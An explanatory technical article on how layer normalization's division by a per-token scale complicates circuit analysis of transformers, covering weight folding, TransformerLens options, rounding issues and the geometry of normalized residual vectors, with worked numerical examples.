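# Layer normalization as a nonlinearity in transformer circuit analysis

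## Where normalization sits in a transformer and why it breaks the sum over paths

Layer normalization is an operation inside a neural network that rescales a vector of activations to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Almost every large language model applies it many times because it makes training faster and more stable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network performs. One common approach, circuit analysis, splits a model's output into contributions from separate parts and follows each one from input to output. Layer normalization complicates this because it divides every contribution by a number that depends on all of them, so they can no longer be cleanly separated.

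### The model and its normalization layers

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token that could come next. An embedding matrix $W_E$ first turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has vectors of 768 coordinates and 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The final vector at each position is therefore the embedding plus 24 layer outputs.

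Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. For every pair of positions, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$, which sets how much position *i* takes from position *j*. These weights, called the attention pattern, come from a softmax, a function that turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head then multiplies the vector at position *j* by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, weights the result by $A_{ij}$, and adds it to the stream at position *i*.

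An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimensions. After the last block, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token.

The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition. Later models mostly use the arrangement that *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes as pre-norm: normalization sits inside the branch, ahead of each attention or MLP layer, and one further normalization follows the last layer. The stream stays unnormalized and each layer works from a normalized copy. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, lists two such layers in each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks and one before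 the unembedding, which makes 25. Everything below concerns pre-norm models. (In the older arrangement the plain sum of layer outputs fails even sooner, since the division acts on the stream directly.)

### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation now usually written LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

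The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every token. The mean $\mu$ and the scale $\sigma$ are computed from the vector being normalized, so each token has its own scale at each normalization layer.

Many newer models use RMSNorm instead. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success and dropped it:

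$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed comparably to layer normalization on translation, image classification and other tasks, with 7 to 64 percent less running time. The two formulas give the same scale for a vector whose mean is already zero.

Most of LayerNorm is easy to handle in circuit analysis. Subtracting the mean multiplies $x$ by a fixed matrix, the gain multiplies by a diagonal matrix, and the bias adds a constant. Researchers can absorb all three into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division by $\sigma$. This step is not linear. Doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma$, so LayerNorm gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$ (up to $\epsilon$), whereas a linear function would double its output. Ba and colleagues list this invariance among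 the method's properties, and it probably helps with training.

### The sum over paths

The decomposition that normalization gets in the way of comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They start from a stripped-down transformer with attention layers only: no MLPs, no biases, no normalization. Now imagine running it twice on the same text. On the first run one records every attention pattern; on the second one inserts the recorded patterns where the model would have computed new ones. Nothing nonlinear remains in the second run, so the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at position *i* are

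$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking which token stands at position *j*, and *h* runs over the heads.

Each term is a path. The first runs straight from embedding to unembedding, and since it moves nothing between positions, it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which. Each of the others passes through one head. Every product of matrices has a row and a column for each vocabulary token, so we can look up how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Elhage and colleagues did this for a one-layer model and concluded that 10 of its 12 heads mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next.

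A second attention layer adds paths through two heads in a row, with terms of the form

$$A^{h_2}_{ij}\,A^{h_1}_{jk}\; W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer becomes a sum of 169 matrix products: one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. Because the terms add, deleting some of them leaves the others unchanged. Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head terms together and found that the loss hardly changed, so they could reasonably concentrate on the remaining 25.

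The models they trained for the 2021 paper applied layer normalization at every read from the residual stream. The main text leaves it out, as one of several simplifications they considered superficial, on the ground that it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". An appendix treats that scaling as a variable reweighting of the path terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey of the field, still follows this convention. It writes the residual stream as a sum of layer outputs, omits normalization from the notation and cites the 2021 paper for the justification.

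### Putting the division back

Take the final normalization first, and suppose the harmless operations have already gone into the weights. Call the separate contributions to the final residual vector $c_1, \dots, c_n$, with the embedding as one of them and the mean already subtracted from each. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and a constant bias, the logits are

$$\sum_m \frac{W_U\, c_m}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_m \lVert c_m\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{m<n} c_m\cdot c_n\Big)$$

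The numerator still splits into one term per component, but the denominator depends on the squared length of every component and the dot product of every pair. After division, each term therefore depends on all the components.

With normalization, how much a component contributes depends on what else is in the stream. If two components add vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, the total has length 5. Deleting the second shrinks the total to length 3 and increases the first component's effect on every logit by two thirds, although its own output has not changed. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, the total has length 1, and deleting the second cuts the first component's effect to a third.

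In deeper models a path collects a scale at every read. With normalization restored, the two-head term from the last section becomes

$$\frac{A^{h_2}_{ij}\,A^{h_1}_{jk}\; W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_k}{\sigma^{\text{final}}_i\;\sigma^{(2)}_j\;\sigma^{(1)}_k}$$

while the direct path has only $\sigma^{\text{final}}_i$ underneath it. The scale $\sigma^{(1)}_k$ does no damage if the stream starts out as nothing but a token embedding, since one can normalize the rows of the embedding table in advance and forget about it. The middle one, $\sigma^{(2)}_j$, depends on everything that the first-layer heads wrote at position *j*, and that includes heads that are not on this path. So even with the attention patterns frozen, the term is no longer a fixed matrix product. Elhage and colleagues name one consequence in their appendix: paths that go through different sets of layers are hard to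 compare, because each set brings its own divisors.

This problem arises even in small models. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines two-layer models that infer a hidden cause from its effects. The final vector is a sum of five outputs (embeddings, two attention layers, two MLPs). Apart from a constant, the log-odds for the cause are a linear readout of that sum divided by one shared scale. When a second, agreeing piece of evidence changes the log-odds, the analysis therefore has to separate the change in the readout of the five outputs from the change in the scale.

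Attention scores have the same problem. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) splits them into terms for token content, position, and the interactions between the two. This split is exact in attention-only models without LayerNorm but approximate with it, and the paper derives the approximation only for the first layer.

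### Softmax and MLPs are nonlinear too

Besides normalization, a transformer has two other nonlinear steps, the MLP activation function and the attention softmax. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They treated LayerNorm as linear, but the other two steps limited their analysis. The MLP activation function prevented them from directly reading off which inputs had activated a feature. The softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the scores in its row, so their method could explain a single score but not its strength relative to the others.

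The softmax and the MLP are both nonlinear, but each one's nonlinearity is confined to a single component. A softmax acts on one head's scores, and once the analyst records the resulting attention pattern, the rest of that head is linear. An MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so an analyst who doesn't understand how the MLP works can still treat its output as one unexplained term in the sum.

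Without normalization, a component can affect a later head directly only if its output overlaps with the directions that the head's matrices pick up. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. With normalization, output that a later head would otherwise ignore still changes the length of the vector, and therefore the scale that normalization applies to everything the head does pick up. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) write in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component therefore affects almost every downstream component. In GPT-2 Small, the output of a head in the first block enters the calculation of the scale in 24 of the 25 normalization layers.

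The coupling may still be weak. A contribution orthogonal to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long changes the scale by about half a percent, which most analyses could safely ignore. The formula shows only that the dependence exists, so one has to measure its size in a given model.

### Why batch normalization would not have this problem

The older batch normalization also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) compute both separately for each coordinate, over a batch of training examples. After training, they replace the batch statistics with fixed estimates for the whole training population. Coordinate *k* then becomes $\gamma_k (x_k - m_k)/s_k + \beta_k$, where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are constants. Ioffe and Szegedy call this "simply a linear transform". An analyst can multiply it into the next weight matrix, so the sum over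 paths still holds.

Ioffe and Szegedy had considered using statistics from a single example but decided against it because the network would lose the absolute scale of its activations. Ba and colleagues chose single-example statistics anyway, for practical reasons. Batch statistics constrain the batch size and work poorly with sequences of varying length, whereas LayerNorm performs the same computation in training and at inference. Because the computation stays the same, the division is still present in the trained model that interpretability researchers study.

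Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might be worth training transformers with batch normalization just to avoid the problem. But Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalization performs worse in transformer language models because its statistics shift between training and inference.

### Three complaints

Heimersheim groups interpretability researchers' complaints about layer normalization into three, one of which concerns the end of the model. If a component writes a direction $v$ into the residual stream, researchers would like to read its effect on the logits as $W_U v$. But the final normalization rescales that effect by a different amount for each token, and adding $v$ changes the amount. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 framework, and colleagues have called this issue "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm". It hinders direct logit attribution, which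 estimates a component's effect by passing its output through the unembedding. Heimersheim expects it to also hinder attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of swapping one activation for another.

Another complaint is that, as derived above, a transformer separates into individual paths only if researchers approximate its normalization layers. In practice, they do this by holding the normalization scale fixed.

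The remaining complaint is that, as of 2024, it was unclear whether normalization does anything important in a trained model's computation. Heimersheim mentions toy models in which LayerNorm is the only nonlinearity and still computes something useful, and a proposal that language models use it to regulate how confident their predictions are. This matters for the other two complaints because anyone who holds the scale fixed assumes that its variation carries no computation worth finding. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting circuit diagram will omit that computation with no visible sign that it is missing.

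## Folding gain, bias and mean subtraction into the weights

An analyst can first move the gain, bias and mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights, however they plan to handle the scale. This step, called folding, leaves the model's output unchanged. It works in a pre-norm transformer because only linear maps read the normalized vector. In each block of GPT-2 Small, the first normalization feeds the attention layer's query and key matrices, whose outputs determine the attention scores, and its value matrix, which is the first half of $W_{OV}$. The second normalization feeds the MLP's input matrix, and the one after the last block feeds the unembedding. The 25 normalization layers therefore fold into 49 matrices, all of which must be updated to keep the output the same.

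### Folding into the matrices that read the stream

Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of $d$ ones and let $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$. Then $Px$ is $x$ with its mean subtracted from every coordinate. The gain is the diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)$. A linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$, placed after LayerNorm, therefore computes

$$W\Big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{Px}{\sigma}+\beta\Big)+b \;=\; W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,P\;\frac{x}{\sigma} \;+\; W\beta+b$$

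The folded weights are $W' = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,P$ and the folded bias is $b' = b + W\beta$. Multiplying each column $k$ of $W$ by $\gamma_k$ and then subtracting each row's mean from its entries gives $W'$, whose rows each sum to zero.

In a three-dimensional example, the stream is $x = (4, 2, 0)$, the gain is $\gamma = (1, 2, 1)$, the bias is $\beta = (0, 1, 0)$, and a single neuron reads the result with $W = (1, 1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The mean of $x$ is 2, so the centred vector is $(2, 0, -2)$, and the scale is $\sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.633$. Dividing by the scale gives $(1.225, 0, -1.225)$. The gain doubles only the second coordinate, which is zero, so the vector doesn't change. Adding the bias gives $(1.225, 1, -1.225)$. The neuron adds the first two coordinates, giving 2.225.

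For the folded version, $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma) = (1, 2, 0)$. Its mean is 1, so $W' = (0, 1, -1)$, and $b' = W\beta = 1$. Applied to the uncentred $x$, this gives $2/1.633 + 1 = 2.225$ again. The order of the two steps matters, because centring $W$ first and then multiplying by the gain would give $(1/3, 2/3, -2/3)$ and an output of 2.633.

This fold does not remove all of the mean subtraction. The scale is still the standard deviation of $x$, with $\sigma^2 = \lVert Px\rVert^2/d + \epsilon$, so computing it requires the mean. Replacing it with the root mean square of $(4, 2, 0)$, which is 2.582, would give 1.775 for the same neuron.

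### Centring the matrices that write to the stream

A second method also removes the mean from the computation of the scale. Everything in the residual stream comes from an embedding table or from a layer's output matrix and bias. Replacing each such matrix $A$ by $PA$ and each bias $a$ by $Pa$ gives every contribution mean zero, so the stream changes from $x$ to $Px$. This doesn't change what later layers compute, because each one reads the stream through a LayerNorm that would have subtracted the mean anyway ($PP = P$). In GPT-2 Small, this means editing the token and position embeddings, 24 output matrices and 24 output biases.

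Because the mean is already zero, LayerNorm's mean subtraction does nothing, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. Folding the gain and bias into the weights of the next linear layer, as before, leaves RMSNorm without a gain, which only divides the vector by its root mean square.

In the example, the stream becomes $(2, 0, -2)$, with a root mean square of 1.633. The neuron can now use $(1, 2, 0)$, the weights with only the gain folded in, and still output $2/1.633 + 1 = 2.225$. The weights $(0, 1, -1)$ give the same output on any centred stream, because the two weight vectors differ by a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$.

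Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, work out when this second route is available in an arbitrary network. They trace backwards from each LayerNorm. If the trace reaches a linear layer, one can centre that layer's weights. Multiplication by a constant preserves a zero mean, and a residual addition preserves it if every branch has it. Concatenation breaks the equivalence, and so does a nonlinear operation such as a ReLU whose output goes straight into the LayerNorm. The conversion works for pre-norm transformers because even the MLP ends in a linear map. Guo and colleagues credit this case to Jiang and colleagues (2023). Their own aim is speed rather than interpretability, and exact conversion made inference 2 to 12 percent faster end to end.

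In a model trained with RMSNorm, only the gain should be folded into the weights: $W' = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$. RMSNorm never subtracts the mean, so the direction $\mathbf{1}$ carries information like any other, and centring the weights would remove it. If the example's neuron followed an RMSNorm with the same gain and no bias, it would output $8/2.582 \approx 3.10$, and centring its weights would reduce that to 0.77.

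### The options in TransformerLens

Most researchers do this algebra with software. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for loading language models and recording or editing their activations, has options for it. The table follows the descriptions in the library's *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*.

| Option | Change to the weights | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | moves gain and bias into the reading weights, then centres those weights | same | same |
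| `center_writing_weights` | removes the mean from everything written to the stream | same | same |
| `fold_value_biases` | moves the heads' value biases into one output bias per attention layer | same | same |
| `center_unembed` | subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's | all shift by one shared amount | same |

Unlike the other options, `center_unembed` relies on the fact that adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2), for example, describe the same prediction. The option makes the logits at each position average to zero. This helps with attribution because a component that raises every logit by 3 would otherwise seem to promote the correct token, even though it changes no probability. `fold_ln` also centres $W_U$, but it subtracts a mean taken over the coordinates of the stream, separately for each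 token, whereas `center_unembed` subtracts a mean taken over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate.

Centering the unembedding leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the logits go directly into the softmax. Some models first soft-cap their logits, squashing them smoothly into a fixed range, so shifting every logit by the same amount before the cap changes the probabilities. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) turns `center_unembed` off for these models.

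`fold_value_biases` completes the fold, though it doesn't itself involve normalization. Folding $\beta$ into a head's value matrix $W_V$ adds a constant $W_V\beta$ to the value bias. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so averaging a constant over positions returns the same constant, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens therefore multiplies each head's value bias by that head's output matrix and adds the total to the layer's output bias. On the value path, LayerNorm's learned bias becomes a fixed vector that the attention layer adds at every position, so it shouldn't be attributed to any individual head.

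Until 2026 the library applied all four by default. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loading interface that keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A researcher who moves old code to the new interface without that call will run the same model but read different matrices, so a paper that reports anything about weights should state the version used.

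TransformerLens' guide *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls `fold_ln` mathematically equivalent, but it also tells users who need logits identical to the original model's to leave the whole mode off because folding changes the weights. Both the claim and the advice are sound, but the reason given is imprecise. The logits differ because of rounding and `center_unembed`, which is part of the same mode.

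### What changes when one reads the weights

Folding preserves the function but changes the matrices, and much of circuit analysis consists of reading matrices. In the worked example, $W = (1, 1, 0)$ and $W' = (0, 1, -1)$ point 60 degrees apart. They happen to have the same length, but usually the lengths differ too. Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different input directions, can also change substantially. A two-by-two identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1. After it absorbs a gain of $(3, 1)$, they are 3 and 1, so a matrix that stretched all directions equally now stretches one axis three times as much as the other. Centring the writing weights also changes the length of the stream. In the example, it goes from $(4, 2, 0)$, with length 4.47, to $(2, 0, -2)$, with length 2.83.

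The folded version is usually the better one to read. One could double the same coordinate of the gain and of LayerNorm's bias, halve the matching column in every matrix that reads it, and have exactly the same model. The norms of the raw matrices thus depend partly on how training happened to split a product whose factors never act separately. A note in the TransformerLens documentation, *further comments*, puts it more bluntly: it never makes sense to treat the gain and the following weights as separate objects. (Folding doesn't settle every ambiguity of this kind. One can still double a head's query matrix and bias, halve those of its keys, and change nothing.)

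The gain adds nothing to what the finished network can compute, because the next matrix could apply the same scaling. In *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, the blogger lucaslingle asks why models have a gain at all and points out that OLMo, a language model from the research institute AI2, left it out. A follow-up, OLMoE, performed better with the gain, and OLMo 2 has it, so it probably helps training.

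Unfolded weights are most easily misread when projecting neurons onto the vocabulary. Suppose an MLP neuron writes the direction $v = (2, 1, -3)$, token A has the unembedding vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and token B has $(0, 1, 0)$. The raw projection $W_U v$ gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the final gain is $(1, 3, 1)$, the neuron actually pushes A by 2 and B by 3, both divided by the scale, so the raw projection ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. The TransformerLens developers attach a warning about this to the function that looks up a token's direction in the residual stream.

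The opposite mistake is to apply the gain twice. The Tuned Lens library estimates what a model would predict from its intermediate layers. It applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln` switched off.

GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding (weight tying). After folding, the two are no longer transposes of each other. The embedding only writes to the stream, so it becomes $P W_E$, while the unembedding reads from the stream and becomes $W_E^\top \text{diag}(\gamma)\,P$, where $\gamma$ is the final gain. An argument that relies on tying therefore has to use the original weights, and software that re-ties the matrices when it saves or fine-tunes a folded model will silently undo part of the fold.

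### Where the gain has nowhere to go

Folding requires a linear map that acts directly on the normalized vector, which some newer designs lack. OLMo 2, for example, normalizes the raw output $u$ of each attention or MLP layer and adds $\gamma \odot u/\sigma(u)$ to the stream. The gain can't be folded back into the matrix that produced $u$, because the scale would then be computed from $\gamma \odot u$ instead of $u$. With $u = (3, 4)$ and $\gamma = (2, 1)$, the correct result is $(1.70, 1.13)$. Applying the gain first turns $u$ into $(6, 4)$, which normalizes to $(1.18, 0.78)$. The direction is right, but the length is off by a factor that depends on the token, so multiplying by a constant can't correct it.

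The gain also can't be folded forwards into the next layer's weights, because that layer reads the sum of the stream and this output, and the gain applies only to the output. TransformerLens turns off `fold_ln` for OLMo 2. It also turns off `center_writing_weights`, because layers that read the stream without normalizing it first are affected by its mean.

Queries and keys cause similar trouble in models that normalize them inside each attention head. The query gain $D_q$ and the key gain $D_k$ (both diagonal matrices) come after the divisions by $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_k$, so they can't move back into the query and key matrices. No weight matrix follows them either, only the dot product. Without anything in between, one could at least merge them into a single gain $D_q D_k$. Rotary position encoding prevents that too. It rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's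 position, so that the score for positions *i* and *j* becomes

$$\frac{q_i^\top D_q\, R_{j-i}\, D_k\, k_j}{\sigma_q\,\sigma_k}$$

where $R_{j-i}$ rotates by an angle that depends on the distance. A diagonal matrix passes through a rotation only if it scales both coordinates of each pair equally, and nothing in training forces the learned gains to do so.

A gain that can't be absorbed is still a fixed diagonal matrix, so the analyst can include it as an extra factor in every path that crosses it. The bigger problem with these designs is that they add divisions, one on each layer's output in OLMo 2 and two in each attention score where a model normalizes its queries and keys.

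The standard recipe also fails if the model adds something after the gain. Shortformer-style models add the position embedding to the vector after normalization, immediately before the query and key matrices. Folding the gain into those matrices would rescale the position embedding too, which the original model never does. TransformerLens doesn't allow any of the three normalization-related options for these models.

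It also does not fold mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The obstacle seems practical rather than mathematical. The router and the experts all apply linear maps to the normalized vector, so one could fold the gain into each of them. But the router selects a discrete set of experts, and a rounding error that changes the selection can change the output by far more than the error itself. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the differences between the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, and those of the default implementation had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. The developers recommend skipping weight processing for such models.

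### The small constant and rounding

The constant $\epsilon$ inside the square root doesn't affect folding, because both routes leave the centred vector, and therefore the scale, unchanged. It matters only if one rescales the stream itself, for instance by halving every writing matrix and expecting the division to cancel the change. With $\epsilon$ present, the cancellation is inexact, though the error is tiny for ordinary activations. GPT-2 uses $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, which raises the scale in the worked example by about two parts in a million.

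Rounding is the larger practical concern. The identities above hold for real numbers, but a computer rounds after each step, and a folded model takes different steps. In bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, the difference can look like a bug. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports an example in a GPT-2-sized model. Somani had already replaced the scale with constants by fine-tuning, so the fold absorbed whole normalization layers, but the arithmetic is of the same kind. The folded and unfolded models at first disagreed by a large margin because they rounded differently in BF16. After Somani redid the fold in 64-bit precision and compared the models in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was 0.000066, both models ranked the same token first every time, and the validation loss differed by 0.00004.

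The TransformerLens code likewise prints a warning when someone folds a model in reduced precision, and suggests loading it unprocessed. A researcher who needs the folded weights can follow Somani in folding the model in high precision and comparing its logits with the original's before interpreting anything. If `center_unembed` is on, the comparison should use log-probabilities, since the logits will differ even when the fold is perfect.

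## What the division does to the geometry of representations

After folding, division by the scale is the only operation of layer normalization that no weight matrix can absorb. It gives every residual vector the same length without changing its direction, so later layers receive only the direction.

### Two projections

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split LayerNorm into two geometric steps, because they wanted to know how the resulting shape helps attention. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, which is everything at right angles to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. The scale equals $\lVert Px\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $P$ is the centring matrix from the last section, so dividing by it stretches or shrinks the projected vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm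 does only the second step. Ignoring $\epsilon$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \text{diag}(\gamma)\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{Px}{\lVert Px\rVert}+\beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \text{diag}(\gamma)\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

In the earlier example, $x = (4, 2, 0)$ becomes $(1.225, 0, -1.225)$, which has length $\sqrt{3}$. In three dimensions, LayerNorm's outputs before the gain is applied lie on a circle, while RMSNorm's cover a sphere. In GPT-2 Small, the radius is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$.

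The gain then distorts this shape. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the most careful current treatment, proves that the outputs still lie on a sphere only if all entries of the gain have the same absolute value. The gain usually starts at all ones, so the outputs lie on a sphere in an untrained model and generally on an ellipsoid in a trained one. For RMSNorm, the ellipsoid's axes are the coordinate axes. For LayerNorm, the gain also tilts the hyperplane, so the axes generally point in other directions. With a gain of $(1, 2, 1)$, the circle becomes an ellipse with half-lengths of 1.73 along $(1, 0, -1)$ and 3 along $(1, -4, 1)$. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows how to compute these axes for any gain. The ellipsoid affects comparisons of length or angle between raw normalized activations, but it can be ignored once the gain is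 folded.

Riechers also shows that $\epsilon$ leaves every output slightly inside the surface. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.003 would reach only about 70 percent of the full radius. Ordinary residual vectors are far larger and land almost exactly on the surface.

### What a later layer can recover

Multiply $x$ by a positive number $a$ and add any multiple $k$ of the all-ones vector. Centring removes the second change, since $P(ax + k\mathbf{1}) = aPx$, and the division removes the first, since $aPx/\lVert aPx\rVert = Px/\lVert Px\rVert$. Hence

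$$\text{LayerNorm}(ax + k\mathbf{1}) = \text{LayerNorm}(x)$$

LayerNorm maps every input $a x + b\mathbf{1}$ with $a > 0$ to the same output, so each output corresponds to a half-plane of inputs. For RMSNorm, each output corresponds to a ray, because RMSNorm removes only the length. A negative $a$ flips the sign of the normalized vector, so LayerNorm sends almost the whole plane spanned by $x$ and $\mathbf{1}$ to two points, as Brody and colleagues find.

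The learned gain and bias can't restore the mean and scale that LayerNorm removes. In batch normalization, a gain equal to the fixed standard deviation and a bias equal to the fixed mean could undo the normalization. But LayerNorm computes a new mean and scale for every token, so a single pair of learned vectors can't reverse all of them, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) points out. The lost mean is redundant in the model. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) converts a pre-norm LayerNorm model into an exactly equivalent one with one fewer coordinate in its stream, and recovers the missing coordinate as minus the sum of the others.

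The unnormalized stream still carries the vector's length forward. Suppose two tokens have residual vectors in the same direction, one of length 50 and one of length 200. An MLP gives both the same output, say a vector of length 20 at right angles to them. Adding this output turns the short vector by 22 degrees and the long one by 6. The next layer can then distinguish the two tokens, although the MLP couldn't, because their vectors now point in different directions.

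A model could also encode the stream's length by keeping a reference vector. If every token's stream contained a component of length 10 in a direction that nothing else used, the normalized stream would have $10\sqrt{d}/\lVert x\rVert$ in that direction, and any neuron could read the length from it. A trained network may therefore have encoded the length in the stream's direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) states that a pre-norm layer cannot determine the length of its input, which is true of the division alone but not necessarily of a trained network.

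### Size, angle and interference

For circuit analysis, this means that the length of a component's output doesn't determine its influence. If a component adds $w$ to a stream $x$ at an angle $\theta$, the stream turns by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\lVert w\rVert\sin\theta}{\lVert x\rVert+\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta}$$

For LayerNorm, $x$ and $w$ are the centred vectors. If the stream $x$ has length 100 and the write $w$ has length 20, the write turns the stream by 11 degrees when the two are perpendicular, 7 degrees when they are 45 degrees apart, and zero when they are parallel. A parallel write therefore doesn't change the next layer's normalized input, but it lengthens the stream and so weakens every later write.

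Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, apply the same point to attention heads that should depend on only one kind of information. For example, a head that attends to the previous token needs only a token's position. The stream can be written as $x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}}$, for position, token type and the type of the preceding token. The head's matrices can pick out $x_{\text{pos}}$, but after normalization they receive $x_{\text{pos}}$ divided by the length of the whole sum.

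This interference disappears only if that length is the same for every combination of values. Menary and colleagues prove that each kind of information must then have its own fixed length and be orthogonal to the others. This is much stricter than linear independence, which would be enough without normalization.

If the requirement fails, attention can move to the wrong token. Suppose two tokens score 6.0 and 5.7 for some head, and something unrelated lengthens the first token's stream by 10 percent. Its score falls to 5.45, below the second token's. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. In transformers trained to add numbers, they found a rate of about 1 percent when they artificially perturbed the lengths by up to 10 percent. That rate measures how sensitive the models were, not how often interference occurs on its own. They expect a well-trained model to have learned to manage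 interference on familiar inputs.

### Why late writes turn the stream less

The stream gets longer as layers add to it. In the simplest idealization, which Figliolia and Millidge use, it starts at length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything so far. After $l$ additions the length is $\sqrt{1+l}$, and the $l$-th addition turns the stream by $\arctan(1/\sqrt{l})$. The first addition turns it by 45 degrees, and the twenty-fourth, the last in GPT-2 Small, turns it by less than 12 degrees.

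In real models, the residual stream often grows faster. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, and found that the stream lengthened by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, its length grows by a factor of about 4.9. A perpendicular write of length 10 turns a stream of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but after that growth the same write would turn the stream by only 1.2 degrees.

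But in GPT-2 XL, the outputs of the attention and MLP layers also grew, at roughly the same rate as the stream, although attention outputs seemed to fall off after about layer 30. So the dilution mostly affects old content. If a vector is written at layer 5 and never changed, its share of the stream falls to a fifth of its original value by layer 41.

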